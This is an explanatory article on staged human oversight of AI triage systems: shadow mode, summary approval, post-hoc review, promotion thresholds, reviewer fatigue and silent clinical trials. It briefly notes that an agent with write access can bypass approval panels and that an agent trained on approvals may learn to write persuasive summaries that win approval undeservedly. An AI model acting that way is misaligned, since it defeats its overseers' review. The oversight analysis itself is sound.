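# Human Oversight of AI Triage and Routing: Shadow Mode, Summary Approval and Post-hoc Review

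## What AI triage does and how the three stages of oversight work

AI triage is the use of software, today mostly large language models, to sort incoming work such as support tickets, bug reports and alerts. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and French medical services first used it for dividing patients into immediate, urgent and non-urgent cases when there was not enough care for everyone. In a work queue, triage means deciding what an item is, how urgent it is and whether it needs action. Routing means sending the item to the team, person or process that should handle it. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 234 papers, counts routing as part of triage. Separating the two is useful because a system can classify a ticket correctly and still send it to the wrong team.

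Many teams hand a queue to an AI in three stages. In shadow mode, the AI processes real items and records its decisions, but those decisions do not affect how the items are handled. In summary approval, the AI proposes an action in a short summary and carries it out only after a person accepts it in one step. In post-hoc review, the AI acts first, and people check all or some of its actions afterwards. A team promotes a system by moving it to a stage with less human checking and demotes it by moving it back. How good a system's record should be before promotion depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

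### Where AI now sorts the queue

Teams usually automate triage because of volume. Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, receives about 91 bug reports a day and Mozilla about 300, according to Zhao and colleagues, and no human triager can know the expertise and workload of every developer who might take one. Reports therefore bounce from person to person, which software engineers call "bug tossing". The code-hosting company GitHub offers a workflow that labels each new issue (GitHub's word for a ticket) and explains its choice in a comment (*Meet the Workflows*, 2026).

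Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe a customer support system at the company T-Tech in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. The system learned from operators' clicks and now completes some support sessions alone. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) presents an agent that questions a distressed customer before routing the case. Operations teams also need to triage incidents, meaning outages and faults in a running service. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) lists tools for these teams, including Triangle, which triages incidents with several language-model agents.

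Security teams sort alerts, most of them harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that classifies emails users have reported as phishing, and has begun extending it to some cloud and identity alerts. Content moderation is probably the largest of these queues. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would rely less on contractors to review posts. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites the Financial Times as reporting that language models had replaced half of all human review requests by then or soon after.

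### One ticket, three stages

Suppose a company that sells online-shop software receives 500 support tickets a day, of which ten (2%) are urgent. At 9:14 a shop owner writes that since this morning's update, her customers get an error when they try to pay. This ticket should be marked urgent and sent to payments engineering. A plausible mistake would be to mark it normal and send it to billing, the team that answers questions about invoices.

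In shadow mode the AI records the problem type, urgency and team it would have chosen, along with a confidence score and a line of reasoning. The support worker reads the ticket without seeing this record and sends it to payments engineering, so a person still decides where it goes. The log saves the AI's decision when the AI makes it, and also holds hers. If the AI chose billing, there is nothing to undo, and the shop owner never finds out. The drawback is that the company has to run the model in addition to all the human work it already does.

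In summary approval, a person still approves the AI's changes but relies on a summary and may never open the ticket itself. GitHub (2026) launched a version of this for issues in July, and GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes the review panel. The panel shows each proposed change (a label, type, field, assignee or closure) with the AI's reason and a confidence rating. The reviewer can accept or decline suggestions one by one or all at once. For the shop owner's ticket, the panel might show "urgent, payments engineering; checkout errors began after today's release; high confidence", and the change would take effect when the reviewer clicked Accept.

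*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends showing the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of what the agent has done so far. The log should record who decided, why and when. Some teams also log corrections to improve the AI's instructions. Staff at GitHub do this when they check the severity and labels that an AI has drafted for accessibility complaints, according to InfoQ (2026). Declining a bad proposal takes almost no effort, but once someone has accepted it, a colleague has to find the mistake and change the ticket back by hand.

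Requiring approval also delays tickets. If the only reviewer is in a meeting until 10:30, an urgent ticket stays in the approvals panel until then. AWS advises setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

The condition "only after a person accepts" can also be weaker than it sounds. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes approvals as "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can change them without proposing anything. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a stricter arrangement. The agent has read-only access and submits a structured request, which a separate job with write permission carries out. This separation does not by itself involve a person, but it creates a step the agent cannot bypass.

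In post-hoc review, the AI makes the change itself and people see a report later. At 9:15 the ticket is with payments engineering, and nobody has reviewed it on the way. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes one such workflow, which runs several times a day and labels issues with no human in the loop. Each run ends by publishing a table of the issues it classified, with the labels, its confidence and its reasons. Microsoft's agent similarly records a verdict and supporting evidence for each alert. An analyst who disagrees changes the classification and enters a reason, which Microsoft keeps for audit. The agent learns from the correction only if the analyst chooses to teach it, an option so far limited to email and collaboration alerts.

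If the AI had sent the ticket to billing at 9:15 and no one had read the report until five in the afternoon, the reviewer could have reversed the label in seconds, but the shop would already have lost a day of sales.

### The errors that matter

Sending a ticket to the wrong team is the most familiar error. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) calls each reassignment of an incident from one team to another a "transfer hop". Of the incidents detected by automatic monitors, 90.7% went to the right team at the first attempt, while teams reassigned 14.3% of those detected by people. Some of these hops were not mistakes, since a fault may need more than one team. Sending a ticket to the wrong team wastes time, but that team usually notices the error. For example, the billing team opens the shop owner's ticket, sees that it isn't about invoices and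 passes it on.

A false alarm is an ordinary ticket that the AI marks urgent. An engineer drops other work to open it, finds, for example, a question about fonts, and immediately sees that the AI was wrong.

When the AI wrongly closes a ticket or marks it as a duplicate, the company loses that kind of feedback. Suppose the AI mistakes the shop owner's ticket for a repeat of a checkout fault that engineers fixed last month, and closes it. Staff have little reason to open a closed ticket, so the correction depends on the customer. Some designs involve the customer earlier. The feature in GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) shows up to three possible matches while the reporter is still filling in the form, and lets the reporter decide whether to continue. Under another project's instructions, of which Glama hosts a copy, a bot lists the suspected duplicates and announces that it will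 close the issue in three days unless someone objects with a comment or a reaction. Both designs rely on the person who knows the case best, but a reporter who has given up waiting will not object.

A missed urgent item is the hardest error to notice, largely because it is one of many unflagged items. Precision is the share of the AI's urgent flags that are right, and recall is the share of truly urgent items that it flags. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports precision and recall above 90% for its agent's handoffs. If both were exactly 90% in the 500-ticket queue, the AI would flag ten tickets, nine of them correctly, and leave one urgent ticket among the 490 it didn't flag. Staff check the AI's work whenever they handle a flagged ticket, but nobody hurries to open the other 490. A reviewer who read 50 of those at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding the missed ticket.

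Overall accuracy doesn't help in finding missed urgent tickets. If ten of 500 tickets were urgent, a system that never marked anything urgent would classify the other 490 correctly, for an accuracy of 98%, but would miss all ten urgent ones.

How easily people notice a miss also depends on the stage. In shadow mode, a person still triages every ticket, so a miss shows up as a disagreement if that person caught it. In summary approval, it looks like one more routine proposal, such as "normal, billing", in a long run of correct ones. In post-hoc review, it can go unnoticed. Microsoft's agent, for example, leaves an alert open for an analyst if it classifies the threat as real, and resolves the alert if it classifies the threat as false. An analyst therefore sees any false alarm that the agent classifies as real, while a real attack that it classifies as harmless leaves the list of open work.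 The agent tags the incident and explains its verdict, but somebody has to look for the miss among a great many correct dismissals. Microsoft describes most user-reported phishing as false alarms with rare threats hidden among them, so a miss may well go unnoticed until it causes damage.

### GitHub's rollout ladder

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes four steps for moving an agentic workflow from reporting to acting. Agentic workflows are automations that a language model runs from written instructions. The workflow begins in report-only mode. In the second step, the staged preview, it runs in full on real events, but the platform skips every write and shows what the workflow would have written. For a label, according to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the preview shows the item and the labels the workflow would have added. In the third step, shadow evaluation, the workflow writes to a target outside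 production, such as a disposable copy of the repository. In the fourth step, it writes directly to the live system.

A staged preview tests the workflow's decisions, such as whether it would have sent the shop owner's ticket to the right team and marked it urgent. Shadow evaluation, the third step, tests the write path, meaning the permissions, calls and jobs that turn a decision into a change. Even when the decisions are right, the job may lack permission to assign tickets to payments engineering, or two runs may start on the same ticket and both post a comment. A preview cannot expose either fault because it writes nothing. A workflow can also pass every test of its write path while filing checkout failures under billing. GitHub therefore recommends shadow evaluation only where the write path itself needs checking, and treats the preview as usually enough when the main risk is bad decisions.

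The names of these stages can mislead. GitHub's "staged preview" is what most people call shadow mode, in which the system runs on a real queue without affecting it, while its "shadow evaluation" is a rehearsal on a separate test target. T-Tech's rollout begins with a "logging" phase, which records what human operators do, typically for a week, before there is a model to compare them with. When a vendor reports a month "in shadow", it is therefore worth asking whether the system saw real items and whether it wrote anything anywhere. The ladder also has no stage at which a person accepts each change to the live system; GitHub offers that separately, through the approvals panel.

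### One system at several stages

Teams can set the stage for each type of action, so one system is often at several stages at once. In Staged Mode, a team can keep pull requests (proposed code changes) in preview while posting comments for real. *New to Product Intelligence* (2025), from the issue-tracker maker Linear, gives the example of a rule that always applies the suggested team and assignee but applies only particular labels, such as "bug". Settings in Linear's *Triage Intelligence* can also differ between teams. AWS sorts actions by their impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk ones while keeping an operator informed, and waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible.

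Teams can divide the queue by slice as well, a slice being a subset such as one issue type or customer group that the team measures separately. A cautious team with the 500-ticket queue might arrive at something like this:

| Action | Login tickets | Payment tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Add a topic label | Post-hoc review | Post-hoc review |
| Send to a team | Post-hoc review | Summary approval |
| Set the urgency | Summary approval | Shadow mode |
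| Close as duplicate | Summary approval | Shadow mode |

A confidence threshold, the score above which the AI acts alone, divides the work more finely, item by item. Under GitHub's default setting, high-confidence changes apply automatically and the rest wait for a person, so the AI may label a ticket by itself but need approval to close it. T-Tech trains a second model, a critic, on operators' past acceptances and rejections. The critic scores each proposed action that would affect the customer or the company from 0 to 1, and the system executes only actions whose score reaches a threshold. T-Tech sets that threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the actions that pass, for example 90%. Both kinds of threshold stop only mistakes that score low, so if the AI misses an urgent ticket and the score is high, no person reviews the mistake before it takes effect.

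T-Tech's own figures suggest why the division by action is useful. Over one week, operators accepted 91.7% of the AI's proposals to transfer a chat and 84.81% of its proposals to close one, but only 50.81% of the messages it drafted to customers. An average over all three would hide these differences. Averages can also hide differences between languages in content moderation. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI systems handle nuance badly, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average. Both claims can be true, because an average over all languages can improve while results in some of them get worse.

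A company can also move the AI back to an earlier stage of oversight for just one type of issue. T-Tech groups its traffic into clusters by issue and monitors each one. When its measurements show a problem in a cluster, it switches off automation for that cluster only. Operators then go back to approving the AI's proposals there while the company gathers new corrections and retrains the model.

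## What theory says about when to ask, act or review

The three stages have precedents in undersea vehicles and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had to decide how far a machine should go before a person steps in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles. Their report is the usual starting point for the "levels of automation", a ranking of ways to divide a task between a person and a computer. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, print a ten-level version. At level 1 the machine offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores its supervisor. Much of what teams do with a ticket queue falls in between:

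| Level | What the machine does | In a ticket queue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | A suggested label that the worker applies herself |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves | Summary approval |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | A bot that closes a suspected duplicate after three days without an objection |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Post-hoc review with a report on every action |
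| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Post-hoc review in which people open the log when something looks wrong |

Shadow mode doesn't fit on the list because the worker does everything, as at level 1, yet the AI also reaches a complete decision of its own. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lets a designer set a different level of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In shadow mode, the AI does the first three by itself and never does the fourth.

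Under the same scheme, a worker in summary approval gives up gathering and analysing the information to the AI but still makes the final choice. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Approving triage decisions is a different job from triage, and someone can be good at one but bad at the other.

### Consent and exception

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report (Billings, 1991), describes a distinction close to the one between summary approval and post-hoc review. Under "management by consent", the automation works toward its goals on its own but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. The first example Billings knew of was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under "management by exception", the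 automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects.

Billings expected "smart" decision aids to need a long period of close monitoring, and thought that requiring consent was one way to provide it. That is a fair argument for putting summary approval between shadow mode and post-hoc review. But he added that the consent "must be informed consent", and that researchers did not yet know how to stop it becoming perfunctory. Informed consent is hard to give from a one-line summary, and requiring extra clicks is unlikely to help. Billings warned that pilots resent tasks that only check they are still there, and find ways around them.

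Under management by exception in the cockpit, a pilot can object while the aircraft is still descending, whereas post-hoc review happens after the system has acted. The duplicate-closing bot allows three days for objections, so it is closer to what Billings meant by management by exception.

Even with a window to object, it is hard to know when to do so. Dekker and Woods studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. They taught the rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, then gave them simulated incidents such as a communications failure or a loss of cabin pressure. Controllers who intervened early had little evidence to justify it and restricted traffic that might not have needed it, while those who waited for evidence had to take over a worsening situation with little time left. Dekker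 and Woods call this a double bind, and argue that training and experience cannot remove it.

They did not think an automatic alert would solve the problem either, because designers typically set its threshold so that it comes too early or too late. A confidence threshold in a ticket queue is such an alert. Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly, where something unusual is happening, from an exception, where whoever is handling it is not coping. The shop owner's checkout failure is an anomaly, but it needs a supervisor only if the AI is mishandling it. If the AI confidently mistakes the ticket for a routine question, it gives no sign of an anomaly or an exception.

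Delay does less harm for most tickets than it does in air traffic control. A question about fonts that reaches the wrong team waits there, while two aircraft on crossing paths keep getting closer. Urgent tickets are closer to the aircraft case, because the problem can get worse while they wait.

### What supervising does to the supervisor

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* raised a problem that affects every level of human supervision. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises it, automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, erodes through disuse the skills those tasks need, and gives people monitoring work that they do badly. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) extends the problem to language models. People automate perception to catch hazards, but a model told to look for particular things may leave out a hazard nobody thought of,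 and a person who trusts the model is then poorly placed to notice.

In the example queue, a worker who triages by hand learns how customers describe a checkout failure before they recognize it as one. After a year of accepting the AI's summaries, she has had much less practice, yet the company now relies on her for the cases that are hard for the AI.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* supports part of this experimentally. Thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. While it worked, people performed best when it carried out the actions. When it failed, they recovered less well if it had been carrying out the actions for them. This happened within a laboratory session, so it is better evidence for a loss of involvement than for a slow loss of skill.

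Billings describes a similar reliance in aviation, where crews came to treat warning systems installed as backups as their main source of warning after years of dependable service. In two accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently failed to check that their aircraft were correctly set up for take-off, and the automatic warnings that should have alerted them did not work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more intermediate work than a person can read. The person must repeatedly make expert judgments while getting less practice at the underlying task, and their approvals become quicker and less careful. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent can learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that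 win approval without deserving it. In a triage queue, the acceptance rate would then rise without the decisions improving.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, workers' own accounts of losing concentration, and a brain-imaging study of people writing essays with a language model. None of this evidence is about triage, and they call the training loop "potential". They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate while an agent asks its user to authorise actions. The reply is weaker for ticket labels than for coding agents, since a reviewer can check a label in a minute by opening the ticket, though she may not open it.

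The most useful remedies on their list do not depend on the reviewer noticing that she is tired. They include regular work without the AI, rotation between tasks, seeded errors, and having the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the AI's. Shadow mode already includes this last remedy, so it keeps reviewers in practice, although it takes the most labour of any stage. When a team promotes its AI beyond shadow mode, it gives up that practice along with the extra work.

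Requiring a person in the loop by policy does not solve the problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people largely cannot do what such policies require. He thought the policies could even legitimize flawed systems.

### When approval is worth its cost

How much a weak reviewer matters depends on the cost of errors. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one proposal and *C* the cost of an error that takes effect. The AI is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer stops a share *d* of its errors, called the catch rate.

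If the AI acts alone, the expected cost per item is (1 − *p*)*C*. If a person reviews the proposal first, the company pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors she misses, for a total of *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*C*. Approval is the cheaper arrangement only when

*c* < *d*(1 − *p*)*C*.

Put the other way round, the AI should act alone once *p* is above 1 − *c*/(*dC*).

Suppose a review takes half a minute and a wrongly routed ticket wastes 20 minutes. The AI should act alone above *p* = 0.975 if the reviewer is perfect (*d* = 1), and above *p* = 0.875 if the reviewer catches one error in five (*d* = 0.2).

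A worse reviewer lowers the bar for letting the AI act alone because the half-minute of review catches fewer errors, not because the AI is any safer. At *p* = 0.9, the company loses an average of 2 minutes per ticket if the AI acts alone, 2.1 if the weak reviewer checks its proposals, and 0.5 if a perfect reviewer does. The rule compares only acting alone with asking for approval. The company would do better to improve its reviewing than to drop it, and it could also leave the tickets with people. The answer depends on *d*, which controlled experiments have measured in people who approve AI proposals.

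Missing an urgent ticket does far more damage than losing 20 minutes. Suppose the damage is equivalent to losing a working day, or 480 minutes. Of the 490 tickets a day that the AI does not flag, one is urgent, so its verdict of "not urgent" is right 99.8% of the time. Reading all 490 summaries takes 245 minutes, so approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer has at least a 51% chance of catching the urgent ticket. A perfect reviewer would easily justify the time, but one who catches only a fifth of errors would not, even though the stakes are high.

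In this rule, *c* should include the delay while an urgent ticket waits for the reviewer, as well as the half minute she spends reading. It should also account for the correct proposals that reviewers reject. *p* has to be the real chance that the AI is right. A language model's stated confidence is often too high, and T-Tech's critic instead estimates the chance that an operator would accept the action. If operators tend to accept a certain kind of mistake, a critic that learns from them will let it through.

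*When to Trust the Map* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies carefully built thresholds to a security task. The system matches each public description of a vehicle software flaw to attack tactics and techniques from an industry catalogue. It combines the model's consistency over repeated runs with a separate check against the text to estimate the chance that the match is right. Matches above an upper threshold go through automatically, those below a lower one go on hold, and an analyst reviews the rest.

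In the strictest mode, 49 of 185 proposed matches went through automatically, and 43 of those (87.8%) were right. With the example's costs, that is just accurate enough to let the AI act alone if the reviewer is weak, and far too low if she is perfect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 77.8% to 95.9%, so the true accuracy could easily be below the 87.5% needed with a weak reviewer. The threshold for accepting matches automatically is also uncertain. Heo and colleagues set it at 0.74 using a development set of 62 flaws, and when they resampled that set, the interval for the threshold ran from 0.43 to 0.94. Accuracy in the automatic group stayed between 78% and 90% across this range, and they interpret the spread as a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. That is reasonable, but a team that needs 97.5% accuracy would not reach it at any threshold in the range.

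The threshold could not help with omissions either. The system never proposed 25 of the 98 correct matches, so they were never scored or sent to an analyst for review.

### How much clean evidence promotion needs

Applying the rule requires an error rate, but a team about to promote its AI usually has a short record with few or no errors. A record with no errors can still give an upper bound on the rate. If the true error rate is *q* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large.

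To show that an AI misroutes fewer than 2.5% of tickets, a team needs about 120 cases without an error, which the example queue receives in a morning. To show that the AI misses fewer than 1% of urgent tickets, the team needs about 300 urgent tickets, all correctly flagged. Only 2% of tickets are urgent, so the team has to wait for 15,000 tickets, or 30 days.

A team that looks only at the total can badly misjudge its evidence. After one day of 500 tickets with no errors, it could put the overall error rate below 0.6%. But only ten of those tickets were urgent, and ten urgent tickets without a miss are compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%. Dividing the queue into slices makes the wait for enough evidence longer. If a fifth of urgent tickets concern payments, it takes 150 days to establish a separate 1% bound on the miss rate for urgent payment tickets.

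Good systems can also easily fail the zero-error standard. An AI that misses 0.5% of urgent tickets, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a miss. A team can allow for this by planning a longer trial. Establishing the same bound takes about 475 urgent tickets, or 47 days, with one miss and about 630 tickets with two. The team should not restart the count after each miss and wait for 300 in a row without one, because every system gets such a run eventually. An AI with a miss rate of exactly 1% would do so after about 1,940 urgent tickets on average, or a little over six months.

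These figures all assume independent cases, and tickets often aren't independent. If a payment provider goes down and forty shop owners write in within the hour, their tickets are closer to one test of the AI than forty. Heo and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by grouping near-identical descriptions and keeping each group entirely in either the development data or the test data. A support team could likewise count incidents instead of tickets, although it would then take longer to reach 300.

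The model and the traffic must also stay the same. A new model version or a rewritten prompt produces a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again. A new product or a holiday sale changes the tickets. A vendor that updates its model every few weeks may never leave it unchanged for the 30 days the bound requires, so the team has to assume that some evidence carries over between versions. It could test that assumption by running each new version on the stored urgent tickets, though those won't include new kinds of problems.

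Finally, someone has to know which tickets were urgent. If the people doing the triage in shadow mode overlook the same urgent ticket as the AI, the record won't show the mistake.

### Reviewers who tire

So far *d* has been fixed, which assumes that the reviewer is as alert for her four-hundredth ticket as for her first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) lets *d* fall as the workload grows. The paper studies coding agents that run commands and edit files. A "guard" gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the guard sends the rest to a person.

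Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until it reaches its capacity. After that, each further review lowers its reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, it reaches the floor at the 65th. Sending the reviewer more actions therefore reduces the risk that the guard lets a dangerous action run, but increases the risk that a tired reviewer approves one.

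Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when she was sent everything. The safest share to send was also 64% with a capacity of 10, and it was 72% with a capacity of 50.

The harm comes from harmless actions earlier in the queue, which tire the simulated reviewer and make her more likely to miss a dangerous one later. Even at her lowest catch rate, she stops one dangerous action in five, which is still better than letting them all run automatically without review. The best setting still exceeds her capacity. It sends her 64% of 125 actions, or 80 reviews, well past the point at which her catch rate reaches its minimum.

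Turan's simulation uses real examples of coding agents' actions, chosen to be difficult, and a language model supplied most of the risk scores. Turan alone decided which actions were safe (42), needed approval (52) or should never run (31). He assumed the capacities, the rate of decline, the floor and the perfectly reliable fresh reviewer, and he says the peak follows from the declining curve. Nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers of agent actions. The simulation shows that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, asking about everything is a mistake, but it does not show that 64% is the right share for anyone. That figure is especially unlikely to suit a ticket queue where 2% of items are urgent, since two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous by his own labels.

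He also assumed a penalty of 50 for letting a forbidden action run and 1 for a needless question. With a tireless reviewer, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything. The best policy changed when the reviewer began to tire, although the guard was no better than before.

A separate exercise raises doubts about *p*. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, each labelling the 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 actions as safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, the figure is weak evidence of how far real reviewers would disagree. But where real reviewers do disagree about what counts as urgent, the AI has no single probability of being right.

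Turan's curve gives an illustrative estimate for the 490 unflagged tickets. With a capacity of 25 a day, a reviewer who read every summary would have an average catch rate of 27%, well below the 51% needed to justify the 245 minutes it would take. If she read 50 at random, her average catch rate would be 87%. She would spend 25 minutes and save about 43 on average, so the smaller review is worth doing. But she would find the missed ticket on only about one day in eleven, compared with roughly one in four if she read everything. A company that cares mostly about the missed ticket therefore needs a better way to choose which 50 to read.

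### AWS's promotion rules

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* sets out a full system for promoting and demoting agents. Each agent's last 50 actions give it a score from 0 to 100, which places it in one of four tiers. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. An agent scoring up to 40 can only read and list. From 41 to 70, it can also write, and a person approves high-risk actions. From 71 to 90, it acts and the system flags anomalies for review. Above 90, it has full access, with only an audit afterwards.

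Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in testing. To move up, it must keep its score above the promotion threshold, set five points above the bottom of the next tier, for the whole window of 50 actions. Demotion happens at the bottom of the tier itself, and this gap keeps an agent near a boundary from moving repeatedly between tiers. An agent moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a separate floor or if the system detects an attempt to hijack its instructions.

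The general design of AWS's scheme is easy to defend. If an error costs forty times as much as a review, as in the routing example, leaving a bad agent in place for a day is much worse than supervising a good one for a day longer than necessary. The separate safety floor also makes sense, because an average can hide a serious weakness. The numbers are harder to defend, because AWS gives no data or derivation for them and describes the weights and tier boundaries as a "starting template".

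Fifty actions is a short record, and even with no errors it only shows that the error rate is below about 6%. The example queue processes 50 tickets in a tenth of a day, and on average one of them is urgent. More than a third of such windows would contain no urgent tickets, so an agent could reach the top tier without ever handling one.

The weights also allow odd results. Suppose the accuracy score is the percentage of actions that are correct. An agent with full marks on everything else could enter the top tier, which requires 96 points, with an accuracy of 84%. That is below the cut-off for acting alone in the routing example, even with the weak reviewer. The agent's accuracy could then fall to 64% before its total reached the boundary at 91, unless the safety floor applied first.

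Whether five points is enough to stop flapping depends on how the parts of the score vary. The measured accuracy of an agent that is right 90% of the time will vary by about four points from one window of 50 to another by chance. If only accuracy varies, the total shifts by about one point, and a five-point gap is more than enough. If the other parts vary with it, chance alone could move an agent across the gap fairly often. A team could test this by replaying its own logs, and could choose the window length in the same way.

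Operators' rejections also cap the safety score, so if they reject 30% of proposals, the score cannot exceed 70. This works if operators are paying attention. If an agent is wrong 30% of the time and its reviewer catches only a fifth of the errors, she rejects 6% of its proposals and the cap rises to 94. As a partial safeguard, AWS mixes artificial cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic and checks which tools the agent uses. This can expose errors that an inattentive reviewer misses, provided that the artificial cases resemble those the agent tends to get wrong.

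## Shadow runs: what silent comparison with human decisions has shown

Every promotion rule requires an error rate, and a shadow run lets a team measure it before the errors can affect anyone. The best-documented examples come from hospitals, where researchers call a shadow run a silent trial.

### How a shadow run works

In a shadow run, the system stores the AI's decision on each live item while staff work without seeing that decision. The team later compares the stored decisions with an outcome it trusts.

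The timing of a prediction matters because tickets change. At 9:14 the shop owner's ticket contains only her description of the checkout error. By evening it may also contain an engineer's reply about the payment fault, which would give the answer to an AI that reads the ticket then. GitHub's rollout guidance tells teams to save each prediction at decision time and not to reconstruct it from logs. GitHub's *CorrectionOps*, a page on comparing predictions with later human corrections, lists what to save: the item's identifier, the predicted action, the time and the version of the AI's instructions. A team that rewrote its prompt halfway through the run would need the version to tell which prompt had made which mistakes. An earlier version of the page also says that a language model should not be used to reconstruct the history afterwards. Ordinary code should compute the differences first,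 and the model can then summarise any patterns in them.

GitHub also recommends recording whether a person or a bot made each later correction, whether it was manual, and whether the team trusts the source, because "not every later edit should count as trustworthy truth". If another bot relabels the shop owner's ticket and the log treats that as a human correction, the team is grading one machine against another. However, the sample code on GitHub's page treats an account as a bot only if its name ends with a "bot" tag, so a script that runs under an employee's account would be recorded as a person.

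A shadow run could use the team that finally resolved a case as the trusted outcome, instead of the first human decision. *Automated Issue Assignment* (2021) uses this outcome to evaluate a tool that was already live, routing issue reports at the company Softtech. It counts an assignment as wrong if staff later moved the report. Company policy required the team that resolved an issue to close it, and closures counted towards performance, so teams had a reason to keep the record accurate.

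*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording the work of people and agents, lists evidence a team should gather before promoting an AI. The list includes agreement with human decisions, how often the AI abstains, incidents, delay, cost, and whether performance holds steady across shifts and teams. The protocol sets no thresholds, because an insurer and a support desk need different ones.

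### When live data differ from past data

A model can do well on stored data and fail completely on live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in children's ultrasound images. From August to December 2020, clinicians in Toronto treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. The reference outcome was whether the child eventually needed surgery for the obstruction.

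The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on past images held back from training and 0.50 on live ones.

At its chosen cut-off, the model flagged all 523 kidneys in the live data, so it missed no obstructions. A team that counted only misses would have seen a perfect record, as it would with an AI that marked every ticket in a queue urgent.

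The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the live ones were PNG files. Converting the live images to JPEG first raised AUROC to 0.85.

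That score came from the same images they had used to find the fault, so it could have overstated how well the repair worked. They then retrained the model with the first trial's data included and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The model scored 0.91, which is better evidence for the repair. A support team that fixes its AI after a shadow run likewise needs to test the fix on new tickets.

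Problems with the data supply also dominated the silent run of CHARTwatch, a system that predicts which patients on a general medical ward will die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes its deployment at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Unreliable database connections led the team to drop medications and nurses' notes as inputs, which did not reduce accuracy. During the run, the hospital also replaced its blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive one, so the team had to rescale the new results for the model to use them. A test on a fixed set of old records would not have revealed either problem.

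The silent run also predicted live performance better than the earlier validation had. The team had used past data to set the alert threshold so that 40% of alerted patients would deteriorate. The actual figure was 31% in the silent run and 27% in the 19 months after launch. AUROC was 0.79 in the silent run and 0.76 after launch.

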